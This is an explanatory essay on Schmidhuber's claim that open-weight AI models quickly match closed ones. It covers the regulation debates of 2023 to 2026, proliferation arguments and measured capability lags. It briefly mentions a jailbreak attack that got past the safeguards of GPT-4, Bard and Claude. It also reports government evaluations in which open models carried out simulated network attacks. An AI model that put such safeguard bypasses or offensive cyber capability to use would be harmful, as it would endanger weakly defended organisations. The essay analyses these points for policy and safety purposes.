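# Schmidhuber's argument that open-source AI catches up, and the case against restrictive regulation

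## What Schmidhuber argued in 2023 and 2024

Jürgen Schmidhuber is a German computer scientist best known for the long short-term memory network (LSTM), a kind of neural network that he and his student Sepp Hochreiter published in 1997. Large technology companies later used it for speech recognition and translation. He is a scientific director of the Swiss AI lab IDSIA, heads the AI initiative at King Abdullah University of Science and Technology in Saudi Arabia, and co-founded the company NNAISENSE. In 2023 and 2024 he opposed strict limits on AI development. The argument attributed to him is that governments cannot contain AI, because openly released models soon match whatever the leading companies build, and that trying to contain it would mostly help those companies against smaller rivals.

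A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, its weights, which training adjusts until the model predicts text well. OpenAI did not release the weights of GPT-4, its best model in 2023. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), an essay on the site fast.ai, complains that the public got a tightly controlled chat interface without full access to the model behind it. Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model. Strictly speaking, an open-source model also comes with its code and information about its training data, but people in this debate often call any open-weight model open-source. The lag is the time between a closed model reaching some level of capability and an open-weight model matching it.

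### The events of spring 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced technology, published an open letter asking AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. If the labs did not agree quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium.

Then, in early May, SemiAnalysis' *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"* made public a memo from inside Google. DailyAI's *AI companies want regulation, but is it for the right reasons?* identifies its author as the Google researcher Luke Sernau. Sernau thought that neither Google nor OpenAI had a moat, meaning something that keeps competitors from taking a firm's customers. He wrote that outside developers were doing things with $100 and 13 billion parameters that Google struggled to do with $10 million and 540 billion, and that customers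 would not pay for a restricted model once a free one was comparable in quality. The programmer Simon Willison thought the memo looked real, and that the analysis stood on its own even if it wasn't. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also took it to be real but disagreed with its conclusions.

Sernau wrote in the memo that open developers were getting their results "in weeks, not months". This describes how fast a small team could work, not how far the best open model trailed the best closed one. In the same passage, Sernau granted that Google's models still held a slight edge in quality. Most of the open models that spring were built on LLaMA, which Meta had trained. Schneier (2023) noted this in *Big Tech Isn’t Prepared for A.I.’s Next Chapter*, and listed Alpaca, Dolly, StableLM and others as recent releases.

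On 16 May Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a US Senate committee that the government should license frontier models, meaning the most capable ones. OpenAI also published a statement proposing to exempt open-source projects below a capability threshold from licences and audits. Bryson (2023), in *OpenAI reveals the anti-regulatory intent of its regulatory disinformation*, saw these proposals as an attempt to create by law the moat, or barrier to competitors, that was missing according to Google's memo.

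That claim about OpenAI's motive is hard to settle, but the exemption has a problem either way. If a regulator sets the threshold at the level of today's best closed model, and open models trail by six months, then in six months the developers of the best open models will need licences too. The exemption lasts only if open models stay well behind or the regulator keeps raising the threshold.

### Why he thought nobody could stop AI

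*Governments and companies won't stop the AI race* is Schmidhuber's response to the pause letter, an opinion piece for the Swiss news site swissinfo that does not mention open models. He predicted that many researchers, companies and governments would ignore the letter completely. The signatories wrote of what "we" should do, and he replied that no such "we" exists, because ten people asked what is good will give ten different answers, some of them incompatible. He argued that governments differ in the same way. Great Power A will reason that if it holds back, Great Power B will go ahead, perhaps in secret, and so will C, D and E. He concluded that a moratorium would only hurt Switzerland's competitiveness.

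In the Guardian that May he repeated that nobody could stop AI internationally, and added that people could use the same tools against bad actors. On 15 June he recorded a long interview with the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk. According to the show notes on the site VoiceRank, he said that "all of this cannot be stopped but it can be channeled". He expected the channelling to come mostly from commercial incentives, since companies want to sell AI that people find useful, and he hoped open-source work would help bring about "AI for all", the motto of NNAISENSE. He also conceded that there is no proof "that we will be safe forever". The last chapter of the interview is titled "OpenAI, Moats, Legislation", so he was discussing this subject six weeks after the Google memo leaked.

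The notes give only the chapter's title, not what he said about the lag, and no known statement of his from 2023 or 2024 puts it at a number of months. His clearest statement came in July 2026, when he told the Big Technology Podcast that no AI company has a moat, because whenever one of them sets a new benchmark record, "a few months later, there's the same thing in open source". The quotation comes from a machine transcript, StationLM's *AI Pioneer Jürgen Schmidhuber* (2026). The host had asked who will capture the value of AI, and he answered that open competition keeps prices down, so whoever puts $1 trillion into data-centre chips today will lose $900 billion of it within five years. He did not discuss regulation in that passage. The chapter title suggests he may well have made the same point in June 2023, but citing the "months" claim as his position that year relies on a remark he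 made three years later.

In a July 2024 interview (Tian, 2024, *Jürgen Schmidhuber*) for the Chinese technology outlet Jazzyear, Schmidhuber argued that computing has become ten times cheaper every five years since 1941. He said this is why his lab's methods from the 1990s now run on billions of smartphones, and why "everybody will profit from this, not just a few big companies". He also doubted the companies' hold on the field because, in his view, scaling up today's language models has little to do with machines that learn as humans do, and someone with a good idea can still transform AI research without enormous resources.

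A sharper version of the cost argument appeared in 2025 in *Interview with Jürgen Schmidhuber*, a post on the forum of the search engine Mojeek. The post quotes him as saying that a data centre worth $500 billion today will be worth $50 billion in five years and $5 billion in ten, and that "AI will not be controlled by a few big AI utilities". The original interview has not been found, so the quotation is second-hand, but he said much the same on the podcast in 2026.

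The cost argument and the lag claim are separate, though people conflate them. A price that falls tenfold in five years drops by only about a fifth in six months, so cheaper chips can't explain how a gap of months closes. The explanation must lie elsewhere, such as in rivals with large budgets of their own or methods that spread quickly between labs. The falling price does support a prediction about who will be able to afford a given capability in a decade.

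### The letter to the European Parliament

The worry about incumbents is best documented in LAION's *An Open Letter to the European Parliament*, which Schmidhuber supported but did not write. LAION, a German nonprofit that assembles open datasets for training AI, sent it to about nine members of the Parliament on 28 April 2023, when the EU's AI Act was still a draft. The letter's other supporters included Hochreiter, the research network ELLIS, and an association of more than 400 German AI companies.

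They opposed a plan to treat all foundation models, the large models that others adapt to many tasks, as high-risk. They warned that such rules "could entrench proprietary gatekeepers, often large firms". Fortune (2023) reported that the draft would have required developers of foundation models to monitor and control how people use them. A company like OpenAI, which offers its model as an online service, can do this at a running cost because every request passes through its own servers. A developer who has published the weights cannot, because people with no formal tie to the developer run and alter the model on their own machines, so the requirement would come close to banning open projects.

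LAION's letter asked for open-source models to be exempted "where appropriate" from rules meant for closed models that companies offer as a service, though Fortune summarised it as a call to exempt them from the Act's requirements. The letter defined an open-source release strictly, to include the data and training code along with the trained model, so a company that published only the weights would not clearly have qualified. The signatories wrote that they "champion AI oversight" and asked for rules proportionate to risk. Hahn reported in *Top researchers on the AI Act* that all of them accepted regulation in principle. Much of the dispute was over the category "general purpose AI", which they found too vague. LAION's co-founder Christoph Schuhmann traced the category to the physicist Max Tegmark, a founder of the institute behind the pause letter.

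This letter therefore doesn't show that Schmidhuber opposes regulation in general. Two of its details also fit poorly with the argument now associated with him.

The signatories asked for public supercomputers on which researchers would test the highest-risk systems "with robust security controls". Controls of that kind make sense only if keeping a dangerous system contained, at least for a while, achieves something. (A supporter's signature doesn't commit him to every sentence, of course.)

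LAION wanted the supercomputers because, as its scientific director Jenia Jitsev told Hahn, large-scale AI research hardly took place in Europe for lack of resources. By the estimates Hahn cites, OpenAI had trained GPT-4 for several weeks on about 25,000 specialised chips. Schuhmann put the price of such a machine at around €2 billion and thought that staying at the front would soon take 100,000 chips. These committed builders of open models were telling legislators that they could not keep up without public money in the same spring that Sernau saw the gap closing "astonishingly quickly". Schuhmann also called it an illusion that anyone could recoup the cost of training by selling access to a closed model, a point Schmidhuber made in 2026.

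### The argument in steps

Schmidhuber made these points in different places and for different purposes, so the full argument is a reconstruction. It runs roughly as follows.

1. When a closed model sets a new record, an open-weight model matches it within months. (His wording of 2026.)
2. Computing becomes ten times cheaper every five years, so ever more people can afford to run a model of given capability. (2024.)
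3. No authority can bind all developers, because each government fears that its rivals will go ahead. (2023.)
4. Nobody can recall weights once they are public. (He needs this step, though he seems to have taken it for granted.)
5. So restrictive rules cannot contain a capability for much longer than the lag. This is the futility conclusion.
6. Restrictive rules impose duties that a large company with a closed model can meet and that small or open developers often cannot. (LAION's letter.)
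7. So restrictive rules shield the incumbents from competition. This is the entrenchment conclusion.

Step 4 is the most secure. Ben Schreckinger, a Politico journalist quoted by DailyAI, observed that new copies of open code can appear as fast as regulators shut old ones down. Schneier thought "sticks" were so hard to use on open-source developers that governments should offer them incentives. Both remarks concern models that are already public, and neither shows that anyone will publish the next one.

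Step 3 doesn't give that assurance either. In Schmidhuber's argument, the great powers keep developing AI because they hope for an advantage, perhaps a secret one, which gives little reason to expect them to share the results. For open models to stay only months behind, at least one developer with a very large budget must keep releasing weights and be beyond the reach of the proposed rule. In spring 2023 the main candidate was Meta, an American company subject to US law. Had Congress forbidden Meta to release more models, everyone would have kept LLaMA and its descendants, but it is unclear who would have supplied a successor. The lag in step 1 therefore depends partly on what the law allows, so a short lag under permissive law doesn't prove that a strict law would fail.

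Even if rules cannot contain AI for long, it doesn't follow that governments should not try. That conclusion also requires the premise that the spread of AI does little harm, or that the harm is manageable. Schmidhuber did believe this, and told Tian that AI currently poses no new existential threats and that hydrogen bombs should frighten people much more. Someone who disagrees with him about the harm could find a delay of a few months very valuable.

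### Whether the two conclusions conflict

Steps 5 and 7 appear to conflict. If rules can't stop open models, they don't protect the incumbents, because customers can keep using the open models. By Sernau's reasoning, nobody would pay for a restricted model when a comparable free one is available. Rules that do protect the incumbents must be keeping open models away from some people, so they are not futile.

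Some versions of the case against restrictive regulation are inconsistent. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* predicts that the licensing proposals of 2023 would make the frontier of AI inaccessible to everyone outside a small number of companies. Rules with that effect would have contained the technology, so a person can't consistently believe both this prediction and the view that restricting AI is futile.

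The milder version holds up because the two conclusions can apply to different people. Under a strict European rule on foundation models, a start-up in Munich that could not afford to comply would stop publishing models, while a developer in a country without the rule would continue. A fraudster in Munich could download the foreign model, but a hospital there, advised by its lawyers, would buy a compliant service from a large American company. The rule would fail to contain the capability and still bring the incumbent a customer. LAION warned of this outcome when it said that Europe would come to depend on "a handful of foreign and proprietary firms".

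Making the futility and entrenchment arguments consistent also narrows them. The futility argument now covers only worldwide containment and people who ignore the law, so a rule might still do some good by governing what hospitals, banks and employers do. The entrenchment argument now depends on how the rule is drafted. In the example, the hospital turned to the incumbent because the law also stopped it from using the foreign open model. If the law had bound only developers inside the EU, the Munich start-up would still have gone out of business, but the hospital could have used the foreign model for free, and the foreign developer would have benefited instead of the incumbent. A restriction protects OpenAI or Google in particular only if it covers the people who use open models as well as the people who make them.

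The lag does give the incumbents a motive to seek legal protection from competition, since the market doesn't protect them. Bryson voiced this suspicion about OpenAI. It is a suspicion of regulatory capture, in which regulated companies shape the rules to serve their own interests. But the incumbents could have this motive whether the rules help them a great deal or not at all.

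## How researchers worried about proliferation replied

Proliferation is the spread of a dangerous capability to more people, companies or states. Researchers who feared it largely agreed with Schmidhuber that open models would follow closed ones before long. But they drew the opposite conclusion, that developers and governments must deal with a dangerous model before anyone publishes its weights. They argued against the general position without naming Schmidhuber, and most wrote years before his 2026 remark about "a few months".

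### A short lag as a reason for concern

If a new closed model could guide an untrained person through building a biological weapon, and open models trailed by six months, anyone could get the same help six months later, without the monitoring a company can do on its own servers. With such a short lag, the safeguards on the best models would soon stop mattering.

Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, call this the "Proliferation Problem". Their group included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, so anyone who suspects regulatory capture has reason to read them warily. Still, their argument rests on the fact that training one of the best models cost tens of millions of dollars in 2023, while running a finished one cost very little. Far more people can therefore misuse a model than could have built it. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing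 Highly Capable Foundation Models*, estimated that the largest version of Llama 2, Meta's open model of that year, cost between $1.7 million and $3.4 million to train, while the chips to run it rented for about $4 an hour.

Anderljung and colleagues also listed how quickly earlier systems had spread. DeepMind overtook OpenAI's GPT-3 with its model Gopher in about seven months. Other researchers took about two years to reproduce and publish an equivalent of AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. Meta gave researchers the weights of LLaMA on application, and someone leaked them within about a week. DeepMind never published Gopher, so only one more company gained the capability, not the public. The list is therefore better evidence that rivals catch up quickly than that everyone does, and Anderljung and colleagues warn that the examples may not be typical.

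The argument also depends on AI having dangerous capabilities. Anderljung and colleagues thought that the models of 2023 did not yet pose severe risks to public safety, but that regulators should assume the next generation might. Seger and colleagues took a similar view, and cited a warning from Anthropic that AI could provide serious help with biological misuse in two or three years. Schmidhuber saw no new existential threat in current AI, so he could accept every figure above without being worried.

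### Nobody can recall published weights

Seger and colleagues wrote that an open release has no "undo" function. A company that offers a model as a service can fix a flaw for every customer at once, or switch the model off. Once a company publishes the weights, it can only offer a corrected version and hope people install it. Some won't, because the correction often takes away something they liked, and anyone planning harm has good reason to keep the old copy. People can also remove the safeguards built into open weights, and the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes the technical remedies as immature.

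Schmidhuber's argument also relies on the fact that a published model cannot be recalled, but this does not count against a rule that applies before publication. If anything, it makes such a rule more valuable, because a developer who withholds a model by mistake can still release it later but cannot undo a mistaken release. Anderljung and colleagues compared holding back a model to the practice in computer security of keeping a flaw quiet until the affected company has had time to issue a patch. Seger and colleagues likewise wanted developers to keep some highly capable models closed "at least initially", and to publish them if society became better able to cope.

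Waiting to publish a model's weights also does harm, some of which may be just as hard to reverse. An essay published by the London policy institute Chatham House (2024) argues that concentrated power is itself a fundamental risk of AI, and that only wider access can reduce it. If companies with closed models lock in their customers in the meantime, publishing the weights later may not restore competition.

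Keeping weights closed also hampers safety research outside the companies. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, pointed out that researchers need a model's weights for several kinds of work on safety, security and interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model). When companies retire closed models, they added, studies that used them become harder to repeat. Seger and colleagues accepted much of this. Instead of open release, they proposed that companies give vetted researchers deeper access through a special interface, or let them download the weights under conditions. They also expected openness to help less than its supporters hoped, because interpretability methods couldn't yet cope with the largest models and academics often lacked the computers to run them.

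The weakness of this alternative is that the company decides who gets to examine its model. Seger and colleagues conceded that a developer might choose friendly auditors, and suggested that governments consider making audits compulsory. Their list of the dangers of openness included an attack that researchers had discovered while working with two open models, and that also got past the safeguards of GPT-4, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude. But the attack exposed a weakness in closed products too, so it could support either side.

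### What a release adds to existing risk

Kapoor and colleagues' more basic objection was that a dangerous answer from an open model matters only to the extent that the person asking couldn't have got it elsewhere. The marginal risk of a release is the risk it adds beyond what closed models, web search and other tools and sources already make possible. They proposed six steps for assessing this risk and applied them to the worry that attackers will use open models to find flaws in software.

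1. Identify the threat. Attackers, from lone hackers to states, automate the search for flaws.
2. Establish the risk without open models. Attackers have long had automatic tools such as fuzzers, which feed a program odd inputs until it breaks. They need only one flaw, while defenders must guard against all of them.
3. Establish the existing defences. Defenders can run the same tools on their own software first, pay outsiders to report flaws, and layer their protections so that one flaw doesn't open everything.
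4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk. In February 2024 Kapoor and colleagues knew of no attacker who had succeeded with one. A closed model might not have stopped such an attacker either, because a request to find a flaw can look the same whether the sender means to fix it or exploit it.
5. Ask how easily society could defend against the new risk. Language models were already extending the reach of one widely used fuzzer, and Google was using them to explain malicious code.
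6. State the assumptions. The analysis holds if defenders keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and if better models don't tip the balance towards attack.

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the added risk was low. Using the same framework, they reached the opposite conclusion about fabricated sexual images of people who hadn't consented, because open image models had already caused documented harm and good defences seemed hard to find. They also checked seven earlier studies of misuse, on subjects from phishing to biological weapons, and found the analysis incomplete in six. Those six could still be right, but on their own they didn't show that open models had increased the risk. The framework isn't enough to decide whether to release a model, since it leaves out the benefits and any unforeseen dangers.

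### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

OpenAI made this kind of comparison before it published gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models, in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) measured what the larger model could do for a skilled attacker with a computing budget in the millions of dollars. They compared it with three Chinese open-weight models and with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged unable to give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

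On OpenAI's four biology tests, gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one and lower on the other three. On four further tests from the nonprofit SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3 on average and roughly three to five points higher than DeepSeek's R1 with web browsing. It clearly beat the other open models on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Wallace and colleagues, who were evaluating the model for OpenAI, its developer, concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological capability to what was already public. They hadn't prepared the rival open models in the same way, so the true difference was probably even smaller.

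*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) cites the same release as a cause for worry, stressing that gpt-oss came within 1.2 percentage points of OpenAI's frontier closed model on tests of troubleshooting and tacit knowledge (practical know-how that manuals leave out). Both readings can be right, because the model was only slightly better than existing open models and slightly worse than a closed one.

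A further problem with comparing a new model to existing open ones is that each release raises the baseline for the next, so the reasoning is sound for any single release but reveals little about the whole series. In the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), Meta justified an open release by saying that its model did no better on biological and chemical tests than similar open models, including gpt-oss. Suppose every new model scores three points above the best open one. Each developer can truthfully call the addition small, but after ten releases the public has a model that scores thirty points higher.

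Comparing language models with the internet alone keeps the baseline fixed. Kapoor and colleagues cited two studies from 2024 in which language models gave people no significant advantage over the internet in finding the information a biological attack requires. By 2026 that had changed, at least for work on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of tasks relevant to biosecurity. Those with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four sets with expert scores, novices with models did better than experts with only the internet. The study tested language models in general, so it doesn't isolate what open weights add.

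Making a weapon also takes much more than answers to questions. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) reviews the evidence and finds large gains in information, but low and uncertain gains across the whole chain of steps to an attack, with no steady rise from one generation of models to the next. The complaint made in 2024 still applies, because most evaluations make no systematic comparison with existing tools, according to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026). This evidence doesn't establish that open weights have already made biological attacks much more likely, or that they have added nothing to the risk.

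### Time to build defences

Even if a capability is bound to spread, a delay helps people who use the time to prepare. Sam Altman made a similar argument at the Technical University of Munich in May 2023, a few weeks after the Google memo leaked. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's open-source days for GPT models are over for now*, he expected very good open models "a few years later, when we know what the limits are". When he asked who wanted OpenAI to publish a future GPT-6 straight after training, many people raised their hands, but he said the company wouldn't do it. Altman had an obvious commercial interest in that answer. The delay he described was also for making the models themselves safe, which helps only if the developers of later open models adopt the methods.

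Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why there should be a delay before others catch up with the leading developer. In their model, performance depends on how much a developer spends on training, and each dollar buys more performance over time as chips get cheaper and algorithms need less computation. Any given level of performance therefore costs less each year, which lets smaller developers reach it, but whoever spends most also gets more for their money and stays ahead. A dangerous capability appears first at a large company, then at medium-sized firms, and eventually among individuals, by which time the large company has something stronger. Pilz and colleagues call the time between the first discovery and the spread to malicious users the "critical period", which ends as soon as the developer publishes the model's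 weights.

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, turned this into a strategy in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). She agrees with much of the futility argument. She thinks trying to permanently stop a fixed level of capability from spreading would be ineffective and oppressive, because that level gets cheaper to reach every year. But she objects that "the open source community" stops there, leaving the danger unsolved. She calls the gap between frontier models and widely available ones an adaptation buffer, a limited time in which people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can strengthen society against it.

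Toner's examples include helping operators of power grids and other infrastructure rework their security, screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment and investing in vaccines. The buffer can be longer than the lag. If testers can see a capability coming a year before it arrives, and open models match it six months after it does, defenders have eighteen months. Toner would also accept limited measures that delay open releases. She doesn't promise that these measures will be enough, since several threats might arrive together, or a new technique might make models that are already public much better at hacking. She excludes the risk that AI systems escape human control, where she has less faith in adaptation.

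By 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also regarded the gap between closed and open models as a window in which defenders with the strongest closed systems can act first, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. Defenders can fix known software flaws in a few months, but they can hardly develop a vaccine or rebuild a hospital's computer network in that time.

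Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan assume an equally short lag but put less weight on delay. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), they argue that if restrictions gain only a few months, the urgent task is to strengthen hospitals, schools and power grids. To gain more time, governments would have to license releases, restrict open weights and perhaps even limit access to closed models. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that modest measures, such as voluntary testing before release, could give defenders useful time. But they argue that governments may waste any time gained, because protecting thousands of hospitals takes money and the cooperation of many agencies, while a rule for a few AI companies needs only one decision. They differ from Toner mostly over how readily governments should impose restrictions.

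### When defenders gain from the same tools

Schmidhuber answered in 2023 that people could use the same tools against bad actors. The history of software supports him well. Kapoor and Narayanan note that fuzzers, which anyone could download, could find flaws on a scale no person could match. Fuzzers became mainly defensive tools, partly because defenders have deeper access to their own systems. Seger and colleagues agree that openness usually favours the defence in ordinary software. Attackers would probably find a flaw anyway, so announcing it tells them little. The repair takes little effort, is usually complete, and reaches most users through automatic updates.

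The claim is weaker where those conditions don't hold, and they can fail in software too. Many schools, hospitals and small public agencies lack the staff to keep their systems secure. In July 2026 AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose developer was about to publish the weights. Their tests, described in the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), included a simulated attack on a company network. According to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the strongest earlier open model, GLM-5.2, reached step 11 and the leading American models reached step 28.5. Because the steps differ in difficulty, these averages are a better guide to the models' ranking than to the size of the gaps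 between them.

The two agencies judged Kimi K3 capable of attacking small, weakly defended company networks on its own, once someone directs it and gives it access to the network. A large software firm can defend itself with a stronger closed model. The owner of a small network could pay to use the same model, but may have nobody to run it or act on what it finds.

Biological vulnerabilities are hard to repair because the human body can't be updated like software, and defenders must develop, test and manufacture a vaccine before it protects anyone. Pilz and colleagues argue, for example, that even a very capable model for predicting protein behaviour may not easily find a cure for a poison designed with a weaker one. Better tools for both sides could therefore still leave defenders worse off. But an attacker also has to obtain materials and equipment and do skilled work by hand. Kapoor and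 Narayanan want governments to intervene at those points, for instance by screening DNA orders, which helps whether or not the attacker used AI.

It also matters whether defenders get the tools first. AISI's window exists because some defenders can use the strongest closed models before attackers have an open equivalent. If companies published every frontier model on the day they finished it, both sides would get it at the same time. Schmidhuber's answer works best where defenders can act as fast as attackers or have been given a head start. In the second case, defenders benefit from the delay that he thought would not last.

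### Catching up depends on who publishes

On the 2026 podcast, Schmidhuber took it for granted that an open equivalent would arrive. Pilz and colleagues give reasons to doubt this. The largest companies have raised their spending faster than anyone else, and they increasingly keep their technical advances secret. For example, OpenAI described the design and training of GPT-2 in 2019 but disclosed almost no such details about GPT-4. Seger and colleagues likewise expected advances at the frontier to come almost entirely from the large labs.

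How quickly small groups can catch up depends heavily on whether larger developers publish their models' weights. Pilz and colleagues report that AI chips doubled in performance per dollar about every two years, and that better algorithms halved the computation needed for a standard image-recognition task every nine months. Together, these trends would halve the cost of matching a given result about every six and a half months. GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million to train. If the same rates held for language models, which is uncertain, a group with $100,000 would have to wait more than five years before it could train an equivalent model from scratch. Yet Toner observes that people can often run something on a good laptop only a couple of years after it required a world-class computing cluster. This is possible because somebody with a much larger budget trained a smaller model and gave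 the weights away.

Those developers can change their minds about openness. Chatham House noted that the French company Mistral started in 2023 as an open lab but kept its Mistral Large model closed in early 2024. The number of developers may also grow, which would make it harder for any one government to lengthen the lag. CAISI saw a growing number of Chinese companies at the open-weight frontier by late 2025.

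This objection is about how soon a capability spreads, and it gives little reason to expect that the capability can be contained permanently. As training costs fall, more developers will eventually reach any fixed level of capability, even if nobody publishes anything. Pilz and colleagues add that followers can catch up on tasks where performance has a natural limit, as happened in the early 2000s with computers reading handwritten digits. If helping a novice make a known pathogen is such a task, having the most advanced model will not let a company protect anyone once cheaper models can help equally well.

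## How far open models have trailed, 2023 to 2026

On 3 December 2026 the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) compared it with closed models on an index of general ability and found that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same level 93 days earlier. That gap fits Schmidhuber's "a few months" well. His figure would have been wrong in 2023, because open-weight models took more than a year to match GPT-4.

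### Measuring a lag

The simplest way to measure the lag is to compare the dates on which closed and open-weight models first reached the same score on a standard test, or benchmark. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI, did this in a November 2024 report with tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, according to TIME. Its researchers also compared training compute, the amount of computation used to train a model. Compute is easy to compare across years, but the comparison is misleading when algorithms improve, because a newer model can then match an older one with less compute.

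A benchmark stops distinguishing the best models once they all score near the maximum, often within months. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by estimating every model's ability and every benchmark's difficulty together on one numerical scale, so researchers can compare models that never took the same test. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is one such scale. The first GPT-4 scores 126 on it, and *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported a record of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026.

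Even with a good scale, the measured lag depends on what the researcher counts. Meta published Llama 3.1 405B on 23 July 2024. In its report, Epoch AI counted from the release of GPT-4 and found that Llama 3.1 405B took 16 months to match it. Raschka puts Llama 3.1 405B only 71 days behind, which is the time between its release and OpenAI's release of GPT-4o on 13 May. Epoch AI later rated Llama 3.1 405B level on the ECI with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best closed model at the time, so by that measure there was no lag for about seven weeks.

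These results conflict less than they seem to, because the time an open model takes to match a particular closed model is different from the age of the best open model's abilities. The two measures diverge when the frontier stops advancing. GPT-4 led the ECI for about a year, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, so an open model could take 16 months to match it and still be close behind the best closed model. Schmidhuber's remark was about the wait after a new record, but most recent estimates give the age of the best open model's abilities.

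### Epoch AI's estimates

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists the organisation's estimates since 2025. Together with the 2024 report, the main ones are:

| Published | Lag | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | About 1 year | Separate benchmarks, with training compute as a second measure |
| August 2025 | 1 year or less | Models small enough for a consumer graphics card |
| October 2025 | 3.5 months (90% confidence interval 1.1 to 5.3) | ECI, average since January 2023 |
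| May 2026 | 4 months (6 on a stricter test) | ECI, average since January 2026 |
| September 2026 | About 7 months | Visual reasoning about assembling IKEA furniture |
| October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | A version of the ECI for cybersecurity |

The twelve months in the first row and the three and a half in the third come from different methods, so they don't show a fall from one to the other. The October 2025 average also covers 2023 and 2024, so much of the difference must come from the method. Epoch AI averaged the wait across levels of the ECI, and counted an open model as having caught up when its score was not significantly lower. For example, it counted DeepSeek-V2, which scored 125, as having caught up with GPT-4, which scored 126, after about 14 months.

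For its May 2026 estimate, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model on each day of the year and looked for the latest date on which the leading closed model had not been significantly better. To test significance, its researchers redrew the benchmark scores at random many times and recalculated the index each time. If the open model came out ahead in at least 5% of these trials, they counted it as having "plausibly" caught up. This test is generous to open models, since a model that loses 90% of the trials still passes. When the researchers required the open model's own score to be higher, the lag grew from four months to six.

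A difference of a point or two can greatly change the estimated lag, as with Kimi K2.6. It scored 151.6 when Moonshot released it in April 2026. GPT-5, from the previous August, had scored 150.0, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from November, had scored 153.5. On the stricter test, Kimi K2.6 was therefore five months behind, but the uncertainty range for its score was 148 to 159, which includes both other models' scores.

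Epoch AI described its four-month estimate of the lag as slightly higher than its earlier figure. But four months is well inside the earlier interval, so the two estimates don't show that the lag grew.

The lag has been longer in cybersecurity. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI), scored 160 on a cybersecurity index, against 157 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March and 162 for GPT-5.5 from April. They warned that some of the scores came from only a few tests. Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, likened GLM-5.3 to their company's Claude Mythos Preview, announced five months earlier, because both can build complete cyberattacks without help. But Mythos Preview scored 165 on the same index, so the two models were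 not equally capable.

In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that leading open-weight models trailed closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 matched a closed model four months older on 70 short tasks. On a long simulated attack, it matched only a closed model nearly seven months older. AISI treats the long-attack result as weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind.

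### From Llama to Kimi

The open models that impressed Sernau at Google in spring 2023 were far from the frontier. Even Llama 2, which Meta released that summer, scored 39.9 on a set of four benchmarks where OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 75.7 (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026, *Are Open Models Catching Up?*), and GPT-4 was already out. A year later, Llama 3.1 405B came close to the best closed models, at least on some measures.

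Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had just predicted the opposite in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays from June 2024. He wrote that the leading labs made nearly all the important advances in algorithms and had stopped publishing them. So within a couple of years he expected "far more divergence ahead" between labs, between countries, and between closed and open models.

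For a few months he seemed to be right. OpenAI introduced o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, and Epoch AI found that it beat the best downloadable model at the time by 20 percentage points on a graduate-level science test and by 29 on a competition mathematics test. On the scale used in *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026), the lag peaked at nearly ten months with DeepSeek V3 in December 2024.

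On 20 January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of its own reasoning model, R1. Raschka puts it 130 days behind the closed frontier, counting from the first public version of o1. Cloutier and colleagues, using different tests, found R1 still 12 points behind. By their measure, DeepSeek caught up after eight and a half months, with an improved version released in May. After R1's success, several other Chinese companies began publishing weights too.

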